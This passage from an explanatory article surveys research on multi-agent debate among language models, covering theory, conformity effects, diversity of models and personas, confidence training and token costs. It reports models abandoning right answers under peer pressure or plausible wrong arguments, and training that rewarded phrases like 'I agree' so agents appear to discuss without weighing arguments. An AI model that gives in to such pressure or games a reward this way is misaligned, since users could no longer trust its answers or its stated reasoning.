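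The record also seems to begin after the first exchange. The same language model scored 81.4% on arithmetic when it answered alone, far above the 54.0% at the start of the record, so the largest change may have come before then. The theoretical model correctly predicts that these debates would bring little improvement, but it doesn't explain why some of them lowered accuracy.

Choi and colleagues ran a closer test on formal logic. They reran the next round five times from the same starting point and compared the average result with that of the round before. In all six comparisons, using two models in a sparse debate, the difference was at most about 2.3 points. This is better evidence for the theorem, though it comes from a single task.

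### A theorem that favours debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion with a different model. Their agents try to work out which underlying idea, or "latent concept", fits the question. A concept might be a way of reading an ambiguous problem or the piece of knowledge needed to solve it. After reading the question x and the responses z₁ to zₙ, an agent's belief in a concept θ is proportional to

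P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

Each response therefore counts according to how much better it fits one concept than another. Suppose the concepts are two readings of a problem, and an agent finds them equally plausible. One peer gives an argument that is four times as likely under the right reading as under the wrong one. Two other peers each give an argument that is 1.2 times as likely under the wrong reading. The odds for the right reading become 4/(1.2 × 1.2), or about 2.8 to 1, so the agent believes it with 74% probability. The correct peer would have lost a vote two to one. If its argument had been only as strong as each of the others, the agent's belief in the right reading would have been 45%.

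Hu and colleagues argue that a round of debate produces more correct answers when the previous round contained at least one response that fits the true concept best. They conclude that the final result of a debate is right more often than the initial majority vote.

| | Choi and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent takes from a response | The final answer, as one count | How well the whole response fits each concept |
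| Right and wrong responses | The same weight | Weight depends on fit, so a right response can count for more |
| First round | May contain no right answer | Contains at least one response that fits the true concept best |
| The question itself | Shapes the starting counts only | Always more likely under the true concept than under any other |
| Relation between agents | Each agent's belief equals the average of those it reads | Responses are independent once the concept is fixed |

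The guaranteed good response, which later papers call a seed, is a strong assumption. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one of three independent attempts will be right only 27% of the time. Independence is also doubtful for copies of one model, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge for agents that share strong biases. Suppose three copies make the same mistake for the same reason, and the mistake is twice as likely under the wrong reading. An undecided agent should lower its belief in the right reading from 50% to 33%, because the three answers amount to one piece of evidence. If it treats the copies as independent, its belief falls to 11%. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same formula to explain how debate can entrench misconceptions that the agents share.

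The proof supports a weaker claim than the theorem states. Hu and colleagues assume that the first vote is no more accurate than the average agent, apart from "minor discrepancies" that become negligible in large groups. But that difference is the entire benefit of voting. If agents are right 60% of the time, a vote among nine is 13 points more accurate than a single agent, and the gap approaches 40 points as the group grows. Without this assumption, the proof shows at most that debate beats a single agent.

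A seed also doesn't guarantee progress. If any right answer in round one counts as a seed in the worked example, the expected belief after the exchange is 61.5% with a seed and 37.5% without one. This matches the first claim of Hu and colleagues, even though the debate gains nothing overall. But a seed also helps the first vote, which is right in 69.2% of the cases with a seed, compared with 66.4% for the vote after the exchange.

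Their experiments, in which seven agents debated for up to ten rounds, agree with the theorem only in part. Debate scored higher than a vote over the agents' first answers in 15 of 22 comparisons, including all six with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Llama 3.1 8B on a set of sports questions, debate scored 74.0% and the vote scored 81.8%.

### What would break the symmetry

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, treat the two theorems as compatible. On their reading, symmetric debate is neutral, and debate becomes corrective when one response carries a stronger signal than the rest. This is reasonable, provided the stronger signals tend to come from correct responses.

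Yoa and colleagues propose having a single leader answer first and consult other agents only when it is unsure. They show that this generally breaks the symmetry condition, but that alone does not make the leader more accurate, as in the ring of four. To prove a gain, they also assume that the consulted agents supply a good response often enough, that the leader benefits when they do, and that it is no worse off when they don't. If the leader were unsure on 30% of questions, received a good response in half of those cases and then became 20 percentage points more likely to be right, the guaranteed gain would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 20, or three percentage points.

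A correct argument could have more influence because it is easier to recognise. A reader can check a calculation line by line, which often takes less skill than finding it, but a bare claim about a scientist's country of birth offers nothing to check. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) states this condition for two agents that disagree before a judge. Both must be able to justify their answers sufficiently, and they must be more persuasive when they defend the correct one.

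Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, which requires an answer key. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy reached 82.9% after five exchanges, compared with 76.9% for the vote. They then replaced the key with the majority answer. In one variant, agents could keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This improved on ordinary debate, but the best average was about 76%, no better than the vote.

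Discussion could also improve the vote if agents stated their confidence. Zhu and colleagues change the counting model so that each answer adds its confidence score instead of a full count. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises, as long as more confident answers are more often correct. In the worked example, if right answers carried a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, one exchange would raise the expected belief from 60% to 63.8%, and the new vote would be right 69.9% of the time.

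However, a vote can also use confidence. Adding up the same scores over the three first answers would give the right result 79.2% of the time, with a coin toss for ties. The example is generous, since scores that separated right from wrong so cleanly would reveal which answer is right. Confidence-weighted debate should therefore be judged against a confidence-weighted vote. The scores must also be calibrated, meaning they match how often the agent is right. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to give calibrated scores because language models often express high confidence in wrong answers.

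### What counting leaves out

The counting model leaves out the content of the arguments. An agent adds one count for an answer whether it reads a careful derivation or a guess. Zhu and colleagues, who build on the model, acknowledge that it reduces changes of belief to simple counting and does not account for an agent improving its answer by thinking again.

The counting model therefore can't explain the debate reported by Du and colleagues in which three wrong first answers all changed to 160, the correct sum. Under this model, each agent would have added three counts to wrong answers and none to 160, so its belief in 160 would have fallen.

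The martingale theorem is therefore best read as a baseline for what happens when agents respond only to how many others chose each answer. Whether a real debate does better depends on two rates. Let p be the agents' accuracy before an exchange, r the share of wrong agents that the exchange corrects and m the share of right agents that it misleads. Average accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − pm.

When 60% of agents start with the right answer, discussion raises average accuracy only if wrong agents switch to the right answer more than 1.5 times as often as right agents abandon it. When 90% start with the right answer, wrong agents must switch more than nine times as often, because right agents outnumber them nine to one.

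## When do debaters talk each other out of the right answer?

Between rounds, an agent with the right answer can keep it or abandon it, and an agent with a wrong answer can correct it, keep it, or switch to another wrong answer. The agents' average accuracy rises when more of them correct a wrong answer than abandon a right one.

The same behaviour can help a less accurate group and harm a more accurate one. If an exchange corrects 20% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, a group that starts at 50% accuracy gains five percentage points, and a group that starts at 90% loses seven.

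Agents also change their answers when a prompt merely tells them to think again. To find out what the other agents contributed, an experiment needs a control in which each agent reconsiders alone.

### Ten debaters against ten separate agents

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares debate with self-correction. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In the debates, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning, with a warning that these might be wrong. In the self-correction control, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a second control, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt by itself harms the answers. All three versions ended with a vote among the ten agents.

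The benchmarks were GSM-Hard, which puts large, awkward numbers into grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of exam questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The table's GSM-Hard row for Qwen2.5 7B covers 1,017 problems, and the remaining rows cover 100 questions each. Every experiment ran three times.

| Model and benchmark | Debate (%) | Self-correction (%) | Unrelated reasoning (%) | Right agents misled (%) | Wrong agents corrected (%) |
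|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

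The first three columns of figures give the accuracy of the final vote, and the last two describe individual agents in the last exchange of the debate. Debate scored below self-correction in every row, though the two Llama gaps could be due to chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses to fragile reasoning, conformity and the vote itself, and the share of each varies by model.

Agents abandoned right answers most often with Ministral on GSM-Hard, where 70% of those that held the right answer dropped it in the last exchange. Much of this was due to the long prompt rather than persuasion, since adding reasoning about unrelated problems to the prompt was enough to cut accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%. Debate scored another 10.6 points lower. In 100 of the 300 runs, self-correction found the answer and debate did not. In 96 of those 100, at least one debater had been right in round one,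 and in 56 a majority had been.

Conformity means adopting an answer because most of the others gave it. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the most common answer among their peers. This probably overstates the effect, because two of their appendix tables define the measure as the share of agents whose answer matches the most common one, whether or not they changed their answer to match. The 85.5% comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where 87.2% of agents already agreed before reading each other's answers. Agreement there ended at 90.1% after debate but only 81.7% after self-correction, which is better evidence of conformity.

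Debate can also improve individual agents more than self-correction does and still produce a less accurate vote. On GSM-Hard, the average Qwen agent was right 56.1% of the time after debate and 54.0% after self-correction, but the team's vote was less accurate after debate. Debate had made the agents' errors more alike, so the vote could correct fewer of them. The same happened with Llama on both benchmarks.

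Bertalanič and Fortuna also measure how often at least one agent had the right answer but the team did not, a gap of up to 32.3 percentage points. This gap is a poor measure of the harm that debate does. On MMLU-Hard, it was larger after self-correction than after debate for all three models, because when ten agents answer a four-option question separately, at least one will often guess correctly.

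Debate scored slightly higher than self-correction in two smaller tests on MMLU-Hard. At a higher sampling temperature, Qwen scored 61.7% with debate and 60.0% with self-correction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen3 8B, which reasons at length before answering, scored 90.0% with debate and 87.0% with self-correction, but on GSM-Hard it scored 72.0% with debate and 73.6% with self-correction.

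### How strongly agents follow a majority

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents first assign a role to every character, then discuss the characters one at a time and revise their answers. Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents, the mix of models, the order of discussion, the number of passes through the puzzle, whether agents saw one another's confidence, and the number of characters.

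Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time, but those that began in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from the wrong majority to the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while in one team Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. A correct minority therefore had a fair chance of persuading the majority only when the majority were strong reasoners. The 3.6% figure describes agents that were wrong to begin with, although *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites it as evidence that agents abandon correct judgments. Starting accuracy was the best predictor of the final result. The order of discussion, a second pass and visible confidence had no significant effect.

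These debates raised the share of four-character puzzles solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3%, and of eight-character puzzles from 3.3% to 36.0%. But the exchange of arguments may account for only part of these gains, because Wu and colleagues had no control in which agents worked through the characters on their own, and a stronger model, GPT-5, could break ties.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate with agents reconsidering alone. They tested three small models, each in groups of three copies. When the first answers split two to one and all three agents agreed after debate, they chose the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. All three agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone. With two of the models, debate still scored about one point higher than a vote over the first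 answers, so unanimity became a less reliable sign of a correct answer even where accuracy rose slightly.

Batra and colleagues measure this loss of independence by calculating how many independent voters the agents are equivalent to. If the correlation between the agents' correctness is ρ, three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents initially disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters. Three agents that had reconsidered their answers alone were equivalent to between 1.70 and 2.10.

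In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) classified 100 failed debates by hand, and most of these failures also came from shared errors. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up but the final selection missed it. The remaining 18 include cases in which a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus, as well as debates that deteriorated through repetition or formatting errors. Being talked out of the right answer was therefore a fairly uncommon cause of failure. The 65 cases are not a measure of the harm done by debate, because the same agents might have been just as wrong alone.

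### When corrections outnumber losses

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of these disputed questions, each agent then reconsidered its starting answer in three separate runs: alone, after seeing the others' bare answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons. When the agents reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers. In the cases where an agent kept its answer when alone, seeing the others' bare answers changed 349 answers from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

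There were more corrections than losses because more agents started with a wrong answer. Of the agents that had kept their answer when alone, 1,811 were wrong and 1,466 were right. The others' answers corrected 19.3% of the wrong agents and misled 20.1% of the right ones.

A wrong agent also needs a correct peer to correct it, and 49% of the wrong agents had none. When Hao and colleagues included only wrong agents with at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers backed each agent's own answer, corrections were 8.75 percentage points more likely than losses. The right answer therefore has some advantage when at least one peer gives it, but the number of peers behind an answer matters far more. In a test with constructed peers, agents ended up right 14.0% of the time when one of their four peers was correct, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

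Harder questions can therefore raise or lower the gain from debate, because more agents need correcting but fewer have a right answer to pass on. In the logic puzzles, the gain shrank from 52 to 33 percentage points as the number of characters rose from four to eight.

Seeing a peer's reasoning makes agents more likely to adopt its answer, whether or not the reasoning is good. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, 487 agents that had resisted answers given without reasoning adopted a peer's answer once they also saw reasoning. Of these, 146 were corrected and 166 were misled. On cases chosen because GPT-4o was prone to such mistakes, it adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when shown the answer alone and 87.0% of the time when the answer came with a plausible argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were misled less often, but adding a plausible argument still raised their rates from 20.0%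 to 37.2% and from 23.4% to 54.4%, respectively.

An agent's written explanation for changing its answer is weak evidence of what caused the change, because the agent may have settled on the new answer before writing the explanation. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents just after they had read their peers' messages and forced them to answer at once. Depending on the model, 48.5% to 65.4% of the agents that went on to change their answer already gave the new one when interrupted. Among agents reconsidering alone, the range was 12.6% to 35.4%.

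Across all the disputed questions in Hao and colleagues' study, the average agent was right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone, 44.5% after seeing only the other agents' answers, and 45.9% after seeing their reasons as well. But the final vote was no more accurate after full debate than after reconsidering alone: it was right on 77.4% of all 4,900 questions in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

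### Attempts to reduce conformity

Hao and colleagues tested a prompt that encourages agents to think independently. They first used the answer key to find agents that were right and would have stayed right alone, and gave the prompt to the 294 of these most at risk of being misled. Harmful changes fell by 13.6 percentage points and accuracy rose by 14.6. They then gave the prompt, without using the key, to the fifth of all agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 points, corrections fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably change. Only the second result is much help in predicting how the prompt would work in practice, because a real system has no answer key.

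None of these experiments hides the vote count while still showing agents every argument. In the closest test, Bertalanič and Fortuna had each Qwen agent read responses from two random peers instead of nine. Final agreement on MMLU-Hard fell from 90.1% to 81.6%, but accuracy stayed at 60.7%, six points below self-correction. Hiding the vote count might not be enough. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that repeating a single assertion can sway a model about as much as a real majority, so a program would probably also have to merge duplicate answers.

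Weighting the final vote by confidence comes too late to help much. In the same experiments on repeated assertions, models that abandoned a right answer typically gave the new, wrong one a probability of about 0.92. Rescaling the probabilities leaves the answers in the same order, so it can't undo the change. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate also makes stated confidence a weaker sign that an answer is right. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents with right answers were 4.2 points more confident than those with wrong answers after self-correction, but only 1.4 points more after debate.

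Keeping an agent's own earlier answer in view can make it much less likely to give in to its peers. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), hiding that answer raised the rate at which Qwen3.5 4B gave in from 8% to 89%. The original protocol of Du and colleagues already keeps the answer in the context. In the same experiments, models that had given in still represented the premise of their original answer internally. Artificially strengthening that representation restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in Gemma.

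The remedy with the best record is to have the agents check their work separately and then vote. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, this raised the vote's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.4%, as much as full debate did, with 36% fewer tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried a single agent with a large token allowance and an instruction to verify its work. It beat debate on MMLU-Hard with all three models, but on GSM-Hard with Qwen it scored 43.5%, against 58.8% for debate. Separate checking can also lower accuracy, as Batra and colleagues found when Llama 3.1 8B agents revised their answers alone.

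## Does it help to make the debaters different from one another?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may not catch one another's mistakes in a debate. Two models trained on different data may fail on different questions, so each could correct the other. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier studies attribute debate's gains to such differences more consistently than to any other cause.

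Debaters can differ in their sampling temperature, their persona (a character or thinking style set by the prompt), their underlying model, or the confidence they state. Changing any of the first three is meant to produce more varied answers, while stated confidence is meant to help agents decide how much weight to give each answer.

Voting also benefits when agents make different mistakes, so whether diversity seems to help debate depends on the comparison. Suppose three models are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time and err independently. Their average accuracy is 76.7%, but a majority vote with one answer from each is right 86.8% of the time. If the three debated and reached 85%, they would beat their own average by about eight points. They would also beat a vote among three independent answers from one of the 70% models, which reaches 78.4%. But they would do worse than a vote on their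 own first answers, and worse than the best model alone. Measuring what the discussion added therefore requires comparing the debate with a vote among the same models.

### Temperature

Ferreira and colleagues compared voting on answers all sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with voting on answers sampled at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0. Across 23 models and four tasks, varying the temperature changed average accuracy by less than half a point, well within chance. They tested voting rather than debate, but the result suggests that varying the temperature doesn't produce a more useful set of answers.

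Raising the temperature for every agent doesn't help much either. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 1.18 distinct answers among five responses from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.8, 1.45 at 1.0 and 1.42 at 1.2. Accuracy was 72.2%, 75.3% and 73.3%, respectively. At higher temperatures the model mostly varied its wording, sometimes giving the same answer in Chinese or Korean, and followed instructions less well.

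### Personas

Ferreira and colleagues used 50 deliberately strange characters in their persona experiments, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, a Soviet-era bureaucrat and an infant who understands only basic sensations. These characters can form 19,600 different teams of three.

To measure how different a team's personas were, the experimenters gave the debating model a one-sentence description of each persona and averaged its internal activations into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The team's diversity score is the determinant of the table of similarities, which equals the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the three vectors. If every pair has similarity s, the score is

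D = (1 − s)²(1 + 2s).

Three identical personas score 0. At a similarity of 0.9 the score is 0.028, and at 0.5 it is 0.5.

For each model, they ranked all 19,600 teams by this score and chose eleven to form a ladder. Rung 0 is the team with the most similar personas, and rung 10 is the team with the most different. Rungs 1 to 9 are the highest-scoring teams in each of the first nine tenths of the ranking. If diversity drives debate's gains, accuracy should rise steadily up the ladder and end above that of a debate without personas. The table shows how far accuracy at the two ends of the ladder fell below that of a debate without personas. All of these debates used three agents and three rounds.

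| Task | Most similar personas (points) | Most different personas (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| Commonsense questions | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies | −7.1 | −3.8 |

Every team lost accuracy on average, and teams with near-identical personas lost the most. The losses from the most different personas on MMLU and biographies could be due to chance. Ferreira and colleagues call this loss a "persona tax" and suggest that playing any character uses up capacity that a small model needs for the task. The loss did shrink as models became more capable, and the length of the persona description explained little of it. But the experiments did not measure capacity directly, and some characters, such as an infant or a contrarian who must always argue against the majority, are poor guides to a maths problem for simpler reasons.

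The ladder is also a weak test of whether varied answers help, because making the personas more different did not change how often the agents disagreed in round one. This result also counts against the proposed explanation for the pattern, that similar personas push every agent towards the same errors.

The averages include some extreme cases. On arithmetic, the most different personas cut Ministral 3 8B's accuracy from 96% to 54% but raised Phi-4's from 66% to 93%. Ministral alone accounts for about a third of the average loss on commonsense questions. The persona teams also ran at a fixed temperature of 1.0, while the debates without personas used a spread of temperatures, though the temperature results suggest that this mattered little. The safest conclusion is that odd personas make small models less accurate. Sensible personas remain largely untested here, and giving a model a persona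 is different from giving it a separate job, such as planning or checking.

### The case for mixing models

Zhang and colleagues tested mixing models with Heter-MAD, a simple change that works with any existing debate method. Each time an agent responds, the program picks a model at random from a pool. In their tests, the pool held GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and each was equally likely to be picked. An agent can therefore switch models between rounds, and three agents will all start with the same model a quarter of the time.

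They applied the change to four methods, including the protocol of Du and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks.

| Debate method | GPT-4o mini only (%) | Llama 3.1 70B only (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' protocol | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

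The reported improvements of 2.7% to 8.2% are relative gains over the average of the two single-model debates. Compared with a debate using only the better model, mixing models raised the original protocol's score by 2.4 points and ChatEval's by 0.3, but lowered AgentVerse's by 1.7. A single chain of thought from GPT-4o mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, more than any of these mixed debates.

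Another experiment supports mixing models more strongly. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents in the original protocol to reason step by step, the mixed debate averaged 79.3%, against 78.2% with GPT-4o mini alone. On MMLU, the mixed debate reached 87.3%, compared with 82.1% for a vote over GPT-4o mini's answers and 83.7% for a vote over Llama's, so the gain can't have come simply from including the stronger model. The two models seem to differ in which questions they can answer. In an analysis of the mixed debates without the added instruction, most of the improvement came from questions that only one of the models could solve. But a vote that pooled both models' answers would have included those correct answers too, and the paper does not report one.

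*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, AAMAS 2026) reported larger gains on questions about cause and effect. It used CLadder, a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions whose answers follow from a stated causal model. The hardest third or so are about counterfactuals, such as whether a student who drank coffee before a test would have scored lower without it. Some questions use nonsense words as variables so a model can't rely on familiar facts.

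The debaters were Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. One, chosen at random, answered first, and the other looked for flaws in its reasoning. If they agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise the first model defended or revised its answer, and if they still disagreed, the second model's next reply was final.

| | Qwen3 before (%) | Qwen3 after (%) | DeepSeek model before (%) | DeepSeek model after (%) |
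|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 84.16 | 89.41 | 78.03 | 87.45 |
| Counterfactuals | 71.53 | 80.35 | 67.94 | 80.04 |

Qwen3 gained over five points from debating a weaker model, and when the models disagreed, debate changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse. The two "after" scores probably cover different questions, depending on which model answered first, because the models failed to agree on only 148 questions (1.5% of the total). That is too few to explain a gap of almost two points if both scores covered the same set.

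Yes-or-no questions favour debate, because one side must be right whenever the two disagree. With more possible answers, both could be wrong. Vamosi and Forkert also compared debate with a single answer from each model. They didn't test a vote over repeated answers or have Qwen3 check its own work, so the gain could come from the extra computation, the second model, or the exchange of arguments. The two models also differ less than their names suggest, because the DeepSeek model was built from Qwen2.5, an earlier member of Qwen3's family.

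### Mixed debates against mixed votes

Ferreira and colleagues ran the missing comparison on other tasks. They formed 80 teams of three models, with no two from the same generation of the same developer's models, and had each team debate for three rounds. As a control, they took three separate answers from each member and chose the most common of the nine. Both methods therefore produced nine responses, three from each model.

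Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The difference before rounding was 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and it was 0.93 points on a second set of problems. Debate won in only 83 of the 320 pairings of team and task, though many of the others were ties. The table groups some of the teams by how well their members did alone. Strong models averaged at least 85%, weak ones less than 60%, and middling ones in between.

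| Team | Debate (%) | Vote over the same models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Three middling | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Three weak | 75.6 | 76.7 |

Accuracy depended mainly on how strong the members were, whichever method combined their answers. In 19 cases, a debate among a mixed team of weak or middling models beat the team's best member by at least ten points. These gains do not prove that the models taught each other anything, because the control, a vote, gained more in the same cases, with an average of 16.4 points against 13.5 for debate.

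In discussion, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Part of this difference may arise because a wrong majority in a mixed team can be two weaker models outvoting a stronger one, which should be easier to reverse. But using the same number of responses to collect more independent answers and vote on them corrected at least as many errors overall. Giving more accurate models heavier votes widened voting's lead over discussion to 1.35 points.

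There were a few exceptions. Teams of three strong models scored 0.44 points higher with debate, a statistically significant gain. Five-agent teams drawn from four models tied with the vote overall, and one version, which included the weakest model twice, beat it by 2.8 points on MMLU. That is one clear win among 20 combinations of team type and task, so the result needs to be replicated. The gain for strong teams is more interesting because it fits the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro result, which hinted that capable models benefit more from debate. Still, a gain of less than half a point would rarely justify the extra reading.

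The best-supported way to use diversity among models of similar strength is therefore to collect their answers separately and take a vote. Zhang and colleagues' results on mixed debates don't contradict this, because they never compared those debates with a vote among different models.

### Choosing varied answers and stating confidence

Selecting among a single model's answers can also make them more varied. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and started the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different final answers as possible. Suppose the ten contain answer A seven times, B twice and C once. The procedure keeps one of each and fills the two remaining places, so A's share falls from 70% to at most 60%. This helps if B or C is right and the agents can recognise it, but if A is right, it reduces the majority for the correct answer.

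Selection reportedly raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's 91.0% looks too high. If the average accuracy of 75.3% at the same temperature is the accuracy of a single response, going from one answer to five added only about four points, and choosing from ten then added about twelve. Extra samples normally add less and less. In ordinary debates, the number of different first answers explained only about 0.5% of the variation in debate's gains for Qwen and less than 0.1% for Llama.

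Second, they had agents give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. Untrained models do this badly. In the causal debates, Vamosi and Forkert found that their models, which had been prompted to be confident, were generally as confident when wrong as when right and yielded more often to a more confident opponent. Sharing such scores could therefore spread errors.

Zhu and colleagues trained agents to state their confidence accurately using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. If w is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward for confidence is proportional to log(w) when the answer is right and log(1 − w) when it is wrong. An agent that is right 60% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 0.6, because stating 0.9 brings a large penalty whenever the answer is wrong. A further stage of training had agents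 read one another's responses, then rewarded them for both right answers and accurate confidence, to teach them to use the confidence scores.

Training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 to 15 percentage points for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for Llama, but the remaining gaps are large. It also led agents to stop discussing the other responses and give only a final answer. To counter this, training rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", which encourages agents to appear to discuss the other responses but doesn't ensure that they weigh the arguments.

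The table shows how much each change added, averaged over the study's six benchmarks. Every debate had five agents and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote over first answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

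Debate with varied first answers scored higher than ordinary debate by 4.6 points for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama. Debate with trained confidence scored higher by 5.2 and 4.2 points. Most of these gains only offset the amount by which ordinary debate had scored below the vote. Combining the two changes was slightly better than trained confidence alone for Qwen and no better for Llama. On the full MMLU benchmark, varied first answers without confidence training scored about two points below the vote with both models.

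Some of the gain from confidence could come from the extra training alone. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained agents to combine varied answers without rewarding accurate confidence. Those agents averaged 74.0% with Qwen and 70.0% with Llama, so the confidence scores seem to have added about two points with Qwen and one with Llama.

The lead over voting is harder to interpret because the vote appears to pool only the five initial answers, while a five-round debate produces 25 responses, or 30 when it starts from ten candidates. The study doesn't include a vote over that many answers or a vote weighted by the trained confidence scores.

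## What does it cost to run several copies, and how can the bill be cut?

A debate costs more than a vote with the same number of responses because every agent also reads the others' answers. This extra reading grows with the square of the number of agents.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose N agents debate for R rounds, the question is Q tokens long, and each answer is L tokens long. The agents write NRL tokens in total. They also read the question in every round, which adds NRQ input tokens.

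The rest of the bill depends on how much of the debate each agent sees. If the program shows only the previous round, each agent reads N answers, including its own, in every round after the first. N agents reading N answers of L tokens for R − 1 rounds adds N²(R − 1)L, so the total is

NRL + NRQ + N²(R − 1)L.

If the program keeps the whole transcript, each agent reads N answers in round two, 2N in round three, and so on. The total becomes

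NRL + NRQ + N²R(R − 1)L/2,

which grows with the square of the number of rounds as well.

In a debate with three agents, three rounds, 500-token answers and a 200-token question, the agents write 4,500 tokens in total. Reading the question in every round uses another 1,800. Reading answers adds 9,000 tokens if the agents see only the previous round and 13,500 if they see all earlier rounds. The table compares the totals with those for a vote with the same number of responses.

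| Debate | Vote (tokens) | Debate, last round shown (tokens) | Debate, everything kept (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 2 rounds | 4,200 | 8,700 | 8,700 |
| 3 agents, 3 rounds | 6,300 | 15,300 | 19,800 |
| 6 agents, 3 rounds | 12,600 | 48,600 | 66,600 |
| 3 agents, 6 rounds | 12,600 | 35,100 | 80,100 |

The debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran used an average of 3.4 times as many tokens as nine votes. Those debates kept the growing transcript, so the 19,800-token debate, at 3.1 times as many, is the right comparison. Their ratio ranged from 2.3 for arithmetic to 4.1 for biographies. The debaters and voters wrote almost the same number of tokens, but the debaters read about ten times as many. For a debate of this size, the formula gives a ratio of at most four, reached when the question is very short. The ratio for biographies was slightly higher, partly because the debaters wrote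 26% more than the voters on that task.

### Prices and delay

Many providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so token counts overstate the difference in price. Caching reduces the difference further. When a prompt begins with text that the system has already processed, the provider can reuse that work and charge less for that part.

The next table applies invented prices to the worked example. An input token costs 1 unit, an output token costs 5, and a cached token costs 0.1.

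| Pricing | Nine votes | Debate, last round shown | Debate, everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens cost the same | 6,300 | 15,300 | 19,800 |
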